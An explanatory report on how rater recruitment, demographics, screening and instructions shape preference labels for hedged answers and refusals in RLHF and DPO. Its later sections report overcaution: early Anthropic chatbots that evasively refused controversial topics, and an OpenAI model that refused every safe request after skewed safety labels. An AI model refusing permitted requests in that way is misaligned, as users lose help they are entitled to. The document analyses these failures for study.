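# How rater culture and demographics shape preference labels for hedged answers and refusals

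## Preference labels, hedges and refusals

A preference label records which of two or more answers to the same prompt a person chose. Companies and research groups that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect many of these labels and use them to adjust how a model answers. Researchers call the people who choose annotators, labellers, crowdworkers or raters. A dataset's rater pool is all the raters whose labels it includes.

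Raters respond to an answer's wording as well as its correctness. An answer may hedge, limiting its commitment to a claim with phrases like "probably", "I'm not sure" or "it depends on your situation", or it may refuse all or part of what the user asked. One rater may see "it depends" as careful and another as evasive. If such reactions vary with country, language or social group, whoever recruits the raters is also deciding, perhaps without noticing, how readily the finished model will hedge or refuse.

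### From a rater's choice to a trained model

InstructGPT, a model OpenAI built shortly before ChatGPT, is a well-documented early case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI made it in three stages. The team started with GPT-3, a model that had only learned to continue text, and hired about 40 contractors. In the first stage, the contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.

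For the next stage, the team used 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each pair yields one preference label, which records which answer ranked higher. The team used these labels to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and estimates, as a single number, how much raters would like the answer.

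In the last stage, the language model answered prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the reward model replaces the raters in the last stage, whatever it has learned about their taste in hedges and refusals applies to every prompt.

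The step from choices to numbers rests on a formula that RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* traces to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Write r_A and r_B for the rewards of answers A and B. Then

P(a rater chooses A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any gap in reward into a probability between 0 and 1, and a gap of zero gives 50%. If a share p of raters chooses answer A, the corresponding gap is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). This is about 0.41 when 60% of raters choose A and about 2.2 when 90% do. Training fits the rewards by minimising the sum of −ln σ(r_winner − r_loser) over all labels. If 100 raters compare the same two answers and 60 pick A, 60 labels push the gap up and 40 push it down, and the sum is smallest when σ of the gap equals 0.6. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes no prediction, so only the gap matters.

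Ouyang and colleagues found that two of their InstructGPT contractors agreed about 73% of the time. Two raters drawn at random would agree only 52% of the time on a pair that splits raters 60:40. If every pair in the InstructGPT data had been equally contested, 73% agreement would correspond to a split of roughly 84:16 and a gap of about 1.6, but the real data surely mixed near-unanimous pairs with close ones.

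The gap of 0.41 does not show which raters preferred which answer. It could come from a pool in which everyone leans slightly towards A, or from one in which half the raters choose A 80% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. Reward models fitted separately to those two halves would rank the answers in opposite orders, with gaps of 1.39 and −0.41. The single number also combines different reasons for liking an answer. RLHF Book lists helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness among the qualities that one score has to cover, and adds that preferences change with context and framing.

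Ouyang and colleagues made a first attempt to test whether labels from some people can stand for those of others. They split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on labels from four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, slightly below the 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. But all of these contractors had passed the same screening test and worked on a dataset that was more than 96% English, so the result is weak evidence about people outside such a pool. The paper describes the tuned model as fitted to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly its labellers and researchers.

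Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal as RLHF, which is to maximise reward minus β times the drift from the starting model, where β sets how heavily drift counts. This problem has an exact solution. The best model gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. For two answers to the same prompt the rescaling cancels, leaving

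new odds of A against B = starting odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β).

Rearranging this equation gives the reward gap in terms of the language model's own probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues substituted that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and trained the language model directly on the labels, a method they called direct preference optimization (DPO). Each label makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less, with more weight on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with much simpler implementation and more stable training. DPO does not reduce the raters' influence, since the model still learns from their labels.

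The last equation also shows that a small majority among raters can produce a strong preference in the model. With β at 1, a 60:40 split multiplies the odds of A by 1.5. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. Actual training only approaches this exact solution, but in both RLHF and DPO, the weaker the penalty on drift, the more a narrow rater preference for refusing, for example, increases the model's tendency to refuse.

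### What counts as a hedge

"Hedging" can refer to three different things. An answer can express doubt about a fact, as in "I think the capital is Nouakchott". It can make its advice depend on circumstances the user has not given, much as a doctor asks about other medicines before recommending one. Or it can stay neutral on a contested question by describing each side's view without endorsing either. A rater might like one kind of hedging and dislike another, so readers need to know which kind the researchers measured to interpret a finding.

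Most of the careful work concerns doubt about facts. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) use linguistic terms to distinguish weakeners, which express uncertainty ("maybe it's"), from strengtheners, which express certainty ("I'm 100% certain"), and from plain statements, which express neither. They showed 25 participants in the United States hard trivia questions with only the opening words of a model's reply, and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. Participants relied on strengtheners nearly 90% of the time and on plain statements about as often, but chose to look the answer up in about 90% of cases with weakeners. The study measured reliance, not preference, but it suggests that readers take the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence. Participants varied widely in their responses to phrases that fell between weakener and strengthener.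 Zhou and colleagues caution that people hedge differently across languages and cultures, and that their own results cover only English and participants in the United States.

### What counts as a refusal

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had people rate different ways of turning down a request, and they distinguish four. A bare refusal, which they call direct, only declines. An explained refusal adds a reason. A redirecting refusal declines and offers something related. Partial compliance gives safe general information and withholds the specific or harmful detail, and by their definition it does not say that the model is declining.

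The table shows these forms and the three kinds of hedge as answers to one invented prompt, "How much wine can I let my 15-year-old have at family dinners?"

| Form | Answer |
|---|---|
| Plain answer | None. Wait until your child is an adult. |
| Hedge: doubt about a fact | Probably none, though I'm not sure how much is known about very small amounts. |
| Hedge: dependence on circumstances | It depends on the law where you live, your child's health and any medicine they take. |
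| Hedge: neutrality | Some families pour teenagers a little wine and others wait until adulthood. People disagree about which is wiser. |
| Bare refusal | I can't help with that. |
| Explained refusal | I can't suggest an amount, because alcohol can harm a 15-year-old. |
| Redirecting refusal | I can't suggest an amount, but I can help you plan a talk about alcohol. |
| Partial compliance | Alcohol affects teenagers more strongly than adults, and many health services publish advice for parents. |

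Rule-following can mean two things in this example. The model might follow a rule itself, declining because its developer's rules forbid advice on alcohol for minors. Or it might recommend that the user follow one, telling the parent to obey the local drinking age. Raters could easily approve of one of these answers and resent the other.

The reasons models give for refusing also vary. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 recent models and classified the replies with an AI judge, which they had checked against 100 hand-coded replies. In 77% of cases, the model replied without doing what the prompt asked. Of these refusals, 70% appealed to ethics or law, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's own rules, and about 1% claimed that the model lacked the ability or the information. More than a third offered a safer substitute. None softened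 the refusal with a hedge such as "I don't think I can do this". Hedges and refusals therefore rarely mix on flagrantly harmful requests, but they are harder to separate on questions like the one about wine.

### Why "I can't say" is hard to classify

If the model answers the parent with "I can't say", the reply is ambiguous because the English "can't" covers ignorance, incapacity and prohibition. It is a hedge if the parent takes it to mean "I don't know" and a refusal if the parent takes it to mean "I'm not allowed to tell you". Partial compliance is equally ambiguous, because the answer omits the amount and the reader can't tell whether the model lacked it or withheld it.

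Researchers differ in how they separate hedged answers from refusals. The grading instructions in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) keep explicit refusal, uncertain knowledge and claimed inability in separate categories, and count a hedged reply as a substantive answer if it answers the question. *Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a coarser scheme that sorts replies to 939 risky questions into six categories, including one for answers that give two perspectives and another for answers with a disclaimer, such as advice to see a doctor. It puts "I don't know" in the same category as "I do not have access to certain data", but gives unwillingness to answer its own category. A classifier trained to apply the scheme misclassified 11.5% of one model's expressions of unwillingness as inability. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the confusion to replies that fit several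 categories.

Other schemes count a stated lack of knowledge as a refusal. The codebook of Li and colleagues lists "I do not have sufficient information to answer this question" as an example of non-compliance. Under a rubric in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a reply is a refusal if it refuses or deflects, but not if it is an incomplete answer. The papers would therefore classify the partial-compliance answer in the table differently. Zheng and colleagues would call it a refusal. Under the 2025 rubric, it would probably count as an answer. Li and colleagues reserve the term "partial compliance" for replies that deliver part of what the user requested, and would most likely code this one as non-compliance that offers a substitute.

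Cruder methods of detecting refusals confuse them with hedged answers even more. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that researchers have often used preset phrases or trained classifiers to detect refusals. A search for "I can't" would count "I can't be sure, but probably none" as a refusal, though it is an answer. Refusal rates are therefore comparable only if they were measured with the same rule.

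Preference labels hold even less information than these codes because they record a choice without the reason for it. A rater who picks "None" over "I can't say" may dislike uncertainty, resent what looks like a refusal, or simply think that "None" is right. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. If both answers to every prompt are refusals, the labels can't show whether raters prefer refusals. A preference for hedges can be measured only when one answer hedges and the other does not, and it is easy to interpret only when the two are otherwise alike.

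### What "culture" and "demographics" stand for

Studies that compare groups of raters seldom observe culture directly. In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 90 papers on culture and language models and found none that explicitly defined culture. The papers used proxies, which are easier to record and which researchers hope will track culture. Region was the proxy in 37 of 90 papers, language in 35 and both in 17. Other papers used ethnicity, religion, age, gender or education. Politics is another proxy that matters for raters. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) still describes culture as broadly and often inconsistently defined in language research.

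Country is an imperfect proxy for a rater's culture. A 60-year-old nurse in Lagos who reads English at work and speaks Yoruba at home belongs to several cultures, but a dataset may record her only as "Nigeria". If Nigerian and American raters label refusals differently, the cause could be politeness norms, but it could also be age, fluency in English or experience with chatbots, and researchers can't separate these without measuring them. Adilazuarda and colleagues add that the usual proxies follow Western debates about diversity and so tend to omit caste, which may matter more to an Indian rater than several of the attributes that researchers do record. They also borrow from anthropology a distinction between thin descriptions, which report from outside how a group behaves, and thick ones, which include the people's own explanations. A table of preference labels split by country is a very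 thin description because it omits the raters' reasons.

Some researchers group raters by cultural zone instead of country. A zone is a set of countries with similar average answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll about family, religion, authority and similar matters. Grouping by zone reflects values more directly than grouping by country, and it pools small national samples. But it still assigns every rater the average of a large group of countries, including raters who moved there last year or who disagree with most of their neighbours.

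## Recruiting the raters

A developer can hire a small team of raters, post the work on a crowdwork platform, pay a data-labelling vendor to find people, or collect votes from the users of a public site. Developers who pay their raters can also set quotas by country or census category. Each method reaches some groups of people more easily than others, and the tests developers use to pick good raters further change who does the rating.

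### Small contracted teams

With a few dozen raters, researchers can train each person, answer questions and correct misunderstandings, but the group's makeup depends heavily on where the researchers recruit. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used labellers whom OpenAI had hired and trained itself, and an optional survey found that they leaned White and American. For InstructGPT, two years later, OpenAI found contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Nineteen of the roughly 40 contractors answered a voluntary survey by Ouyang and colleagues. Their answers on nationality were 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, with the rest spread across seven other countries.

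These percentages represent very few people. Twenty-two per cent of 19 is about four, so one Filipino contractor with unusual tastes would make up a quarter of the Filipino sample. The survey was also anonymous, so nobody can use it to compare the labels of Filipino and American contractors.

Just over half of the respondents called themselves Southeast Asian, but only 22% were Filipino, and the survey recorded no other Southeast Asian nationality. The published categories do not include South Asian, so Bangladeshi and Indian respondents probably picked the nearest option. An analyst with only the ethnicity column would have grouped Filipino and Bangladeshi raters together.

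The survey remained a standard reference after OpenAI moved on to other models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) relies on the InstructGPT paper to describe OpenAI's labellers, and notes that the company discloses few details about how it collects feedback.

### Crowdwork platforms

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, collected about 80% of the data described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) through Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a crowdwork website where people pick up short paid tasks. Raters chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn and chose one. Anthropic also hired people on Upwork, where it could pay by the hour and found it easier to reward careful work, but MTurk workers were much faster.

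Anthropic invited only MTurk workers in the United States who held the platform's "master" qualification. It had tried the general and international workforce and judged, from spot-checks rather than a systematic study, that their data was considerably worse. Someone spot-checking English conversations may well mark workers down for unfamiliar English as well as for carelessness. The decision excluded workers outside the United States before anyone had compared how they label.

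The table compares the people who answered OpenAI's survey with two groups that Anthropic reported separately: its general workers and a smaller set of "select" workers it chose for continued work.

| | InstructGPT respondents | Anthropic, general workers | Anthropic, select workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 19 | 115 | 28 |
| Women | 44% | 52% | 46% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 25% | 46% |
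| University degree | 89% | 64% | 71% |
| White | 32% | 82% | 68% |

The two companies published their papers within about a month of each other and used overlapping methods, but their raters had little in common apart from education. If the resulting models had differed in how readily they hedged, the raters would have been only one possible cause, because the prompts, instructions and models also differed.

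Raters on these platforms tend to be better educated than the public. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes a pool of 324 crowdworkers in the United States who tried to provoke harmful answers. The pool was 79% White, close to the national figure of 75.8%, but 66% had a college degree, compared with 32.9% nationally. People aged 25 to 34 were over-represented among raters for Google's LaMDA chatbot, which *LaMDA* (2022) attributes to how the company recruited them. A pool can therefore match the population on one characteristic but differ greatly on another that may affect raters' preference for caveats just as much.

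Some researchers don't ask raters about their demographics. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), a paper on training chatbots, reports no demographics for its own raters and instead cites 2018 figures for MTurk as a whole, with 75% of workers in the United States and 16% in India. Platform averages are a poor substitute for a survey, because a country filter or a few very active workers can make the pool for one task differ considerably from the platform.

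### Screening for agreement

Developers need some way to exclude people who click at random. OpenAI screened candidate raters for InstructGPT in four ways. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with OpenAI's researchers on each task. They also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which researchers scored from 1 to 7, with a soft cutoff of 6. Finally, they said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge for sensitive speech. According to Ouyang and colleagues, OpenAI asked this because it could not legally hire contractors by demographic group and wanted a team that could together cover many kinds of sensitive content.

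Agreement tests screen out inattentive people, but they also screen out attentive people who disagree with the researchers, and both can get the same low score. Suppose a candidate must match the researchers on at least 15 of 20 comparisons. People who judge hedges as the researchers do match them on 80% of comparisons, while equally careful people who find hedges evasive match them on 65%. By the binomial formula, about 80% of the first group pass and about 25% of the second. If the candidates are split evenly between the two groups, about 77% of those who pass will come from the first.

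The numbers are invented, but they show how a modest difference in taste becomes a large difference in who gets hired. To check for this, a developer can compare pass rates by country and look at which items the rejected candidates missed. The test is measuring taste if people from one country fail mostly on comparisons between a hedged answer and a plain one.

OpenAI's results give some reason to doubt that screening labellers for agreement is necessary. The company hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. These labellers agreed with one another about 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group. The two groups may not have judged the same answers, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that screening made labels more consistent.

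Anthropic selected raters by their writing and deliberately did not filter them by their labels. Its researchers guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be good judges. When they later compared the crowdworkers' choices with their own, the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time. Not filtering by labels left more room for views unlike the researchers' own, but also made the labels noisier.

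Selecting raters by their writing also filters the pool. In the table above, the select workers are less White and younger than the general workers, with 11% over 44 compared with 39%. With 28 people, these differences could be due to chance, and Anthropic did not design the comparison to isolate the effect of selection. Still, a developer who keeps the best writers of English should expect the pool's demographics to change.

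Screening raters for effort is less likely to exclude people because of their culture than screening them for which answers they prefer. An item that tells the rater to pick the second answer has a correct response in any culture, and so does a comparison in which one answer is about the wrong topic.

### A few raters can supply most of the labels

Pay per task rewards speed, and some people do far more tasks than others. Early in Anthropic's project, roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic then reviewed those workers and chose from among them a select group to invite to continue. In the red-teaming project, about 50 of some 300 workers produced about 80% of the attacks.

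Statisticians can express this concentration as an effective number of raters. If rater i supplies a share w_i of all labels, then

effective number = 1 / (w_1² + w_2² + … + w_n²).

The effective number of raters is the number of equally active raters whose average taste would be as stable as the actual pool's. It equals the head count when everyone contributes equally. If 20 people split 80% of the labels evenly, each has a share of 0.04, and their squared shares add up to 0.032. The effective number is then at most 1/0.032, or about 31, however many other people supply the remaining labels. By the same calculation, the effective number for the red-teaming pool is at most 78.

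When a few raters supply most of the labels, the dataset can even show the opposite of what most raters prefer. In a hypothetical pool of 115 raters, 20 very active ones supply 80% of the labels. They choose a plain answer over a hedged one 70% of the time, perhaps because caveats slow them down, while the other 95 choose it 40% of the time. The plain answer then wins 45% of the time when averaged over raters, but 64% when averaged over labels. A reward model trained on these labels would learn to favour the plain answer, although most of the raters leaned towards the hedged one.

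The simplest remedy is to cap the number of labels per person. OpenAI set a similar cap on prompts, taking no more than 200 from any one user. A developer can also give labels from prolific raters less weight in training. Both remedies require an identifier that links labels to raters. Anthropic did not release one with its 2022 dataset, so outsiders cannot tell which choices came from the 20 most active raters.

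### Users who volunteer

Public sites collect preference labels from people who come to try a chatbot or help a project. Volunteers cost little and bring their own questions, but the developer can't control who takes part. *The PRISM Alignment Project* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reviews several such datasets. OpenAssistant Conversations drew on about 13,500 volunteers. Among the 270 who answered a survey, 89% of those recruited through the chat service Discord were men, with a median age of 26. Aya, a multilingual collection of instructions and answers, had about 3,000 contributors from 119 countries. Despite this unusually wide reach, two-thirds of them were men, most were between 18 and 25, and a few people made most of the contributions.

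Other public collections, such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two anonymous models, record nothing about their users. Coding and similar tasks dominate Chatbot Arena's conversations, as one would expect of a site hosted on Hugging Face, a hub for machine-learning developers. People may have little patience for "it depends" when they ask for working code, but might have more when they ask about a parent's illness.

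Commercial chatbots collect feedback from far more people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes OpenAI's user base, which spanned 193 countries as of January 2024, as a great improvement in diversity. That figure covers everyone who can give feedback, and without a count of those who do, it is impossible to say whether the users who rate answers resemble those who don't.

### Quotas: the PRISM dataset

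Quotas force a recruiter to keep searching once the easiest people to find have signed up. PRISM, a dataset led by researchers at the University of Oxford, is a good example of what quotas achieve. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues report in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that they recruited 1,500 people in late 2023 through Prolific, a platform that supplies research participants.

In the United Kingdom and the United States, Prolific supplied samples of at least 300 people each, matched to simplified census data on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, an open call would have drawn mostly Europeans and North Americans, so the team set up 33 separate country studies and divided the places about equally among world regions. It balanced men and women within countries where it could.

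The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38, but about 65% were White. The pool leaned Western and educated, partly because the census-matched samples came from two Western countries. Most of the regional groups draw on only a few countries, so a result for "Africa" may largely describe one or two national samples. The British and American samples also drifted from recent census figures during collection, and the team could only partly correct this.

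The 1,500 participants first described themselves and their values in a survey. Of these, 1,396 went on to hold conversations, normally six each: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something people in their community would disagree about. Fixing the number of conversations limited how much of the data any one rater could contribute. For each opening message, participants saw up to four answers drawn from 21 models and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Researchers can turn these ratings into preference labels by noting which answer scored higher.

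Two design choices limit what PRISM can show about hedges. First, it required raters to be fluent in English, and 99% of the text is in English. The data can therefore show how people from many countries react to an English "perhaps", but not to its equivalent in Spanish or Zulu. Second, the team told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer so that length would not sway the ratings. The answers still averaged 89 words, but the instruction left the models less room for caveats than they would have in ordinary use.

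Kirk and colleagues used the two census-matched samples to test how much the choice of raters matters. They repeatedly drew a small group at random, chose the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model served everyone else. Groups of 10 or 20 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that the wider population rated poorly. In the American sample, 100 men made worse choices for the population than 100 people drawn from the whole sample. All-White groups of 100 seemed to choose slightly better for the average American participant but worse for non-White participants, a difference that would not show up in an overall average.

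The experiment concerns the choice of a whole model and does not isolate hedging or refusal. In the American sample, even the most popular model came first only 45% of the time when shown with three others.

### A vendor in five countries: Community Alignment

A data-labelling vendor recruits, pays and manages raters for a client. It can reach people who do not read English or use research platforms. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Zhang, Milli and colleagues describe Community Alignment, a dataset that Meta collected through a vendor from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

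Raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. PRISM paid everyone £9 an hour, which is worth much more in some of its 38 countries than in others and may have attracted different kinds of people in each. Meta checked quality with a training phase, attention tests and human audits. The audits covered the reasons raters gave for their choices, which accompany 44% of the comparisons, so a rater who dislikes hedges can pass by explaining why.

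Zhang and colleagues set their dataset beside PRISM and Anthropic's:

| | Anthropic, 2022 | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per rater | Unknown | 6 | 26 |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters in balanced samples | None | 473 | 2,215 |
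| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

The last row matters most for comparing groups. When each prompt has one rater, a Brazilian who rejects a hedge and an Italian who accepts one have usually judged different hedges on different subjects. Community Alignment gave some of the same prompts to many people, which avoids this problem for those prompts. The 26 conversations per rater also let researchers separate a person's stable preferences from the effects of the particular topics that came up.

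Only 61% of the raters belong to the subset balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, so the full dataset reflects whatever mix of people the vendor found. Zhang and colleagues don't call the balanced subset representative, because it does not match national populations on education or region. They use that word only for a separate survey, in which the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people across the same five countries and matched each national sample on education and region as well.

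Meta also changed the answers raters saw, to measure more of their preferences. Zhang and colleagues found that the answers a model usually gives seldom differ much in the values they express. Among sets of four answers to everyday questions, only 15% on average contained one that expressed traditional values, such as an appeal to faith. When they asked a single model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. In Community Alignment, three of the four opening answers came from this method and the fourth was the model's default reply.

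However, the method asked for answers with diverse values, so it would not necessarily produce both hedged and unhedged ones. To learn how Brazilians and Italians feel about hedges, researchers would have to ask for both kinds of answer directly.

### Which country to record

A recruiter who sets country quotas still has to decide whether to classify raters by country of birth, longest residence, current residence or nationality. A woman born in Lebanon might have spent most of her life in France, now live in the United Kingdom and hold Canadian nationality. A dataset with a single country column could list her under any of the four.

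In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) had to assign raters to cultural zones. They worked with the only eight safety datasets they could find that report both demographics and geography. Three record only where raters live now, and one records only nationality. None includes a question about which culture raters identify with.

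Recruiting raters by where they live now is practical, because platforms already use residence to decide who may take a task, and it matches the market in which a developer will release a model. Residence also determines which laws apply to the rater, which could affect how she judges an answer that tells a user to follow the local rules. But it is a weak guide to upbringing, because, as Saakyan and colleagues point out, a recent immigrant may have had little time to adopt local norms. The raters in DIVE, a dataset in their review, all live in the United Kingdom or the United States but were born in more than ten countries.

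Nationality is easy to ask about and may reflect how people see themselves. But people can hold several nationalities, and Saakyan and colleagues warn that crowdworkers may report whichever one earns the highest wages. They therefore prefer country of birth, which gives one answer per person and does not change. For a rater who left Beirut as a small child, however, the country of longest residence is a better guide, because that is where she learned what counts as a polite refusal. Longest residence can mislead about older migrants. Someone who left Nigeria at 25 and is now 60 has spent more of her life abroad, but her sense of manners may have formed in Nigeria.

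For selecting raters, Saakyan and colleagues rank country of longest residence or birth above country of present residence, and country of birth above nationality. They report that analyses of three datasets, including PRISM, support this ranking. It seems a sensible default for studying hedges and refusals, where habits learned early probably matter. PRISM ended up with participants from countries it had not targeted because some Prolific profiles were outdated or wrong, so platform records can't replace asking raters directly.

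The choice of country then affects the choice of cultural zone, sometimes in surprising ways. The Philippines, for example, falls in the "Latin America" zone alongside Guatemala, so an analyst who sorted the InstructGPT contractors by zone would group the four or so Filipinos with the Colombian and the Brazilian.

Raters can give their place of birth, longest residence, current residence and first language in less than a minute. Researchers who collect all four should choose which one will define the groups before looking at the labels, because with four ways to group the same people, one may show a difference by chance.

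## Instructions and written rules

A developer can ask raters which answer they prefer, or give them a written standard, often called a rubric, and ask whether each answer meets it. Suppose a father who lets his teenagers drink a little wine is comparing answers to the earlier question about a 15-year-old. If the developer asks for his preference, he can choose the answer that describes such families without judging them. But if a rubric forbids answers that present underage drinking as acceptable, he has to mark that answer down, regardless of what he allows at home.

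When raters in Brazil and India give different preferences, the developer learns something about the raters, whereas different verdicts under a rubric mean that either someone has made a mistake or the rubric is unclear.

### Asking for a preference and asking about a rule

Zhang and colleagues asked Community Alignment's raters to choose the answer they preferred. One rater explained a choice by praising the answer for its "measured advice" and for recognising that each child develops at their own pace. This rater apparently liked advice that depended on the child, which is a kind of hedge.

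DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used both kinds of question for Sparrow, a 2022 chatbot built to answer factual questions. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes the two tasks. In the preference task, raters read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several continuations. In the rule task, each rater saw one of 23 short rules, such as a ban on offering financial advice. The rater tried to lead Sparrow into breaking the rule, then judged whether it had, on a scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". DeepMind trained separate reward models on the two kinds of label and added their scores together when training Sparrow.

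When DeepMind trained a model on the preference score alone, raters liked its answers much more, but it broke DeepMind's rules more often when people tried to make it do so. Glaese and colleagues note that many of the preference raters had never done the rule task, so they may have picked rule-breaking answers without knowing it.

The team also tested whether specific rules make raters more consistent. It collected 1,078 conversations in which people tried to provoke an early version of the chatbot, and two raters judged each conversation against each rule. One deliberately vague rule banned any statement "that could be considered harmful". The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.37 for the vague rule and 0.53 for the specific harm rules when the team combined their verdicts into a single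 judgement of whether the chatbot had broken any of them.

This is good evidence that specific wording helps, because the raters judged the same conversations. But 0.53 is still far from perfect agreement, and raters agreed poorly on some of the subtler rules, such as the one against microaggressions. In a separate evaluation of the preference task, alpha was 0.44, but the conversations and the question were different, so comparing the two figures can't show whether preferences are more or less consistent than rule judgements.

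The experiment also can't show that specific rules reduce cultural differences. All of DeepMind's raters lived in the United Kingdom, spoke English as their first language and had a university degree, and 81% were White. Even this fairly uniform group disagreed over "harmful". Raters from several countries might disagree more about the vague rule, leaving more disagreement for specific rules to reduce, or they might disagree about the specific rules as well.

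Even DeepMind's preference task gave raters some guidance on which answers to prefer. Before starting, they worked through 5 to 10 practice examples, read an explanation of the expert's choice for each, and then had to pass at least 75% of a set of comprehension checks. Such examples can teach raters how the researchers view caveats, even if the instructions don't cover the subject. A developer who wants to record cultural differences should therefore check the practice examples as carefully as the question raters are asked.

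### How instructions can produce refusals

Anthropic's early chatbots often refused to discuss controversial subjects, and after one objectionable question they could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) attributes this to crowdworkers having rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests.

Bai and colleagues attribute the labels favouring evasive answers to Anthropic's instruction that workers choose the more harmless answer. "I can't answer that" is completely harmless, so a worker who followed the instruction would often choose it over a thoughtful reply that carried some small risk, even if the worker found the refusal irritating. The labels may therefore not show that Americans like evasive chatbots, although most of them came from workers in the United States.

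Bai and colleagues mention another possible cause in a footnote. At each step of the conversation, Anthropic had asked workers to choose the more harmful answer rather than the more harmless one. If a worker chooses an answer that explains how to pick a lock over a curt refusal, the refusal is recorded as the better answer, even if the worker didn't think it was good.

In the tests for "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful, transparent answer to an evasive one when both were about equally harmless. In earlier tests, a model trained to be both helpful and harmless had scored much higher on harmlessness than one trained only to be helpful. Under the new instruction, the gap was much smaller. Bai and colleagues believe it shrank because workers now penalised the harmless model's evasive answers.

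The explanation is plausible, but Anthropic changed its workers at the same time as its instructions. The earlier labels came mainly from MTurk and Upwork workers, while workers from Surge AI, a data-labelling company, did the new tests. Some of the change could therefore come from using different workers. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have had to randomly assign workers from the same source to the old or new instructions.

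Instructions can also fail because they leave something out. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a model at OpenAI that refused every safe request in the test set. The raters had months of experience with similar work and detailed scoring guidelines. They collected four answers to each prompt and scored them from 1 to 7. A well-written refusal earned a 7 if the model should decline the request, but should have scored low if the request was safe.

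OpenAI told the raters to collect varied answers, but it did not say how many of the safe requests needed a refusal among their four answers, and only a third had one. The data therefore contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones, and the reward model learned to score refusals of safe requests almost as highly as helpful answers. These safety labels made up only 1% of the reward model's data, but they were enough to damage the finished model. This could happen even if the raters did not like refusals, because they had compared too few bad refusals with good answers.

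OpenAI corrected the data by inserting a refusal into the set of answers for every safe request, and then trained a second model. It also trained a model with rule-based rewards, in which a language model checks each answer against written statements such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". The total reward is

total reward = reward model's score + w_1φ_1 + w_2φ_2 + … + w_nφ_n,

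where most of the φ's are the checking model's estimates of the probability that a statement is true of the answer, and each w is a weight. The researchers wrote rules that ranked answers by which statements were true of them. They then fitted the weights so that, as far as possible, a better-ranked answer scored at least one point above a worse one.

Members of the research team judged the finished models without knowing which was which:

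| Training | Safe requests answered | Answers free of disallowed content |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 98.1% | 93.6% |
| Helpfulness labels and corrected human safety labels | 84.7% | 100% |
| Helpfulness labels and rule-based rewards | 97.0% | 97.3% |

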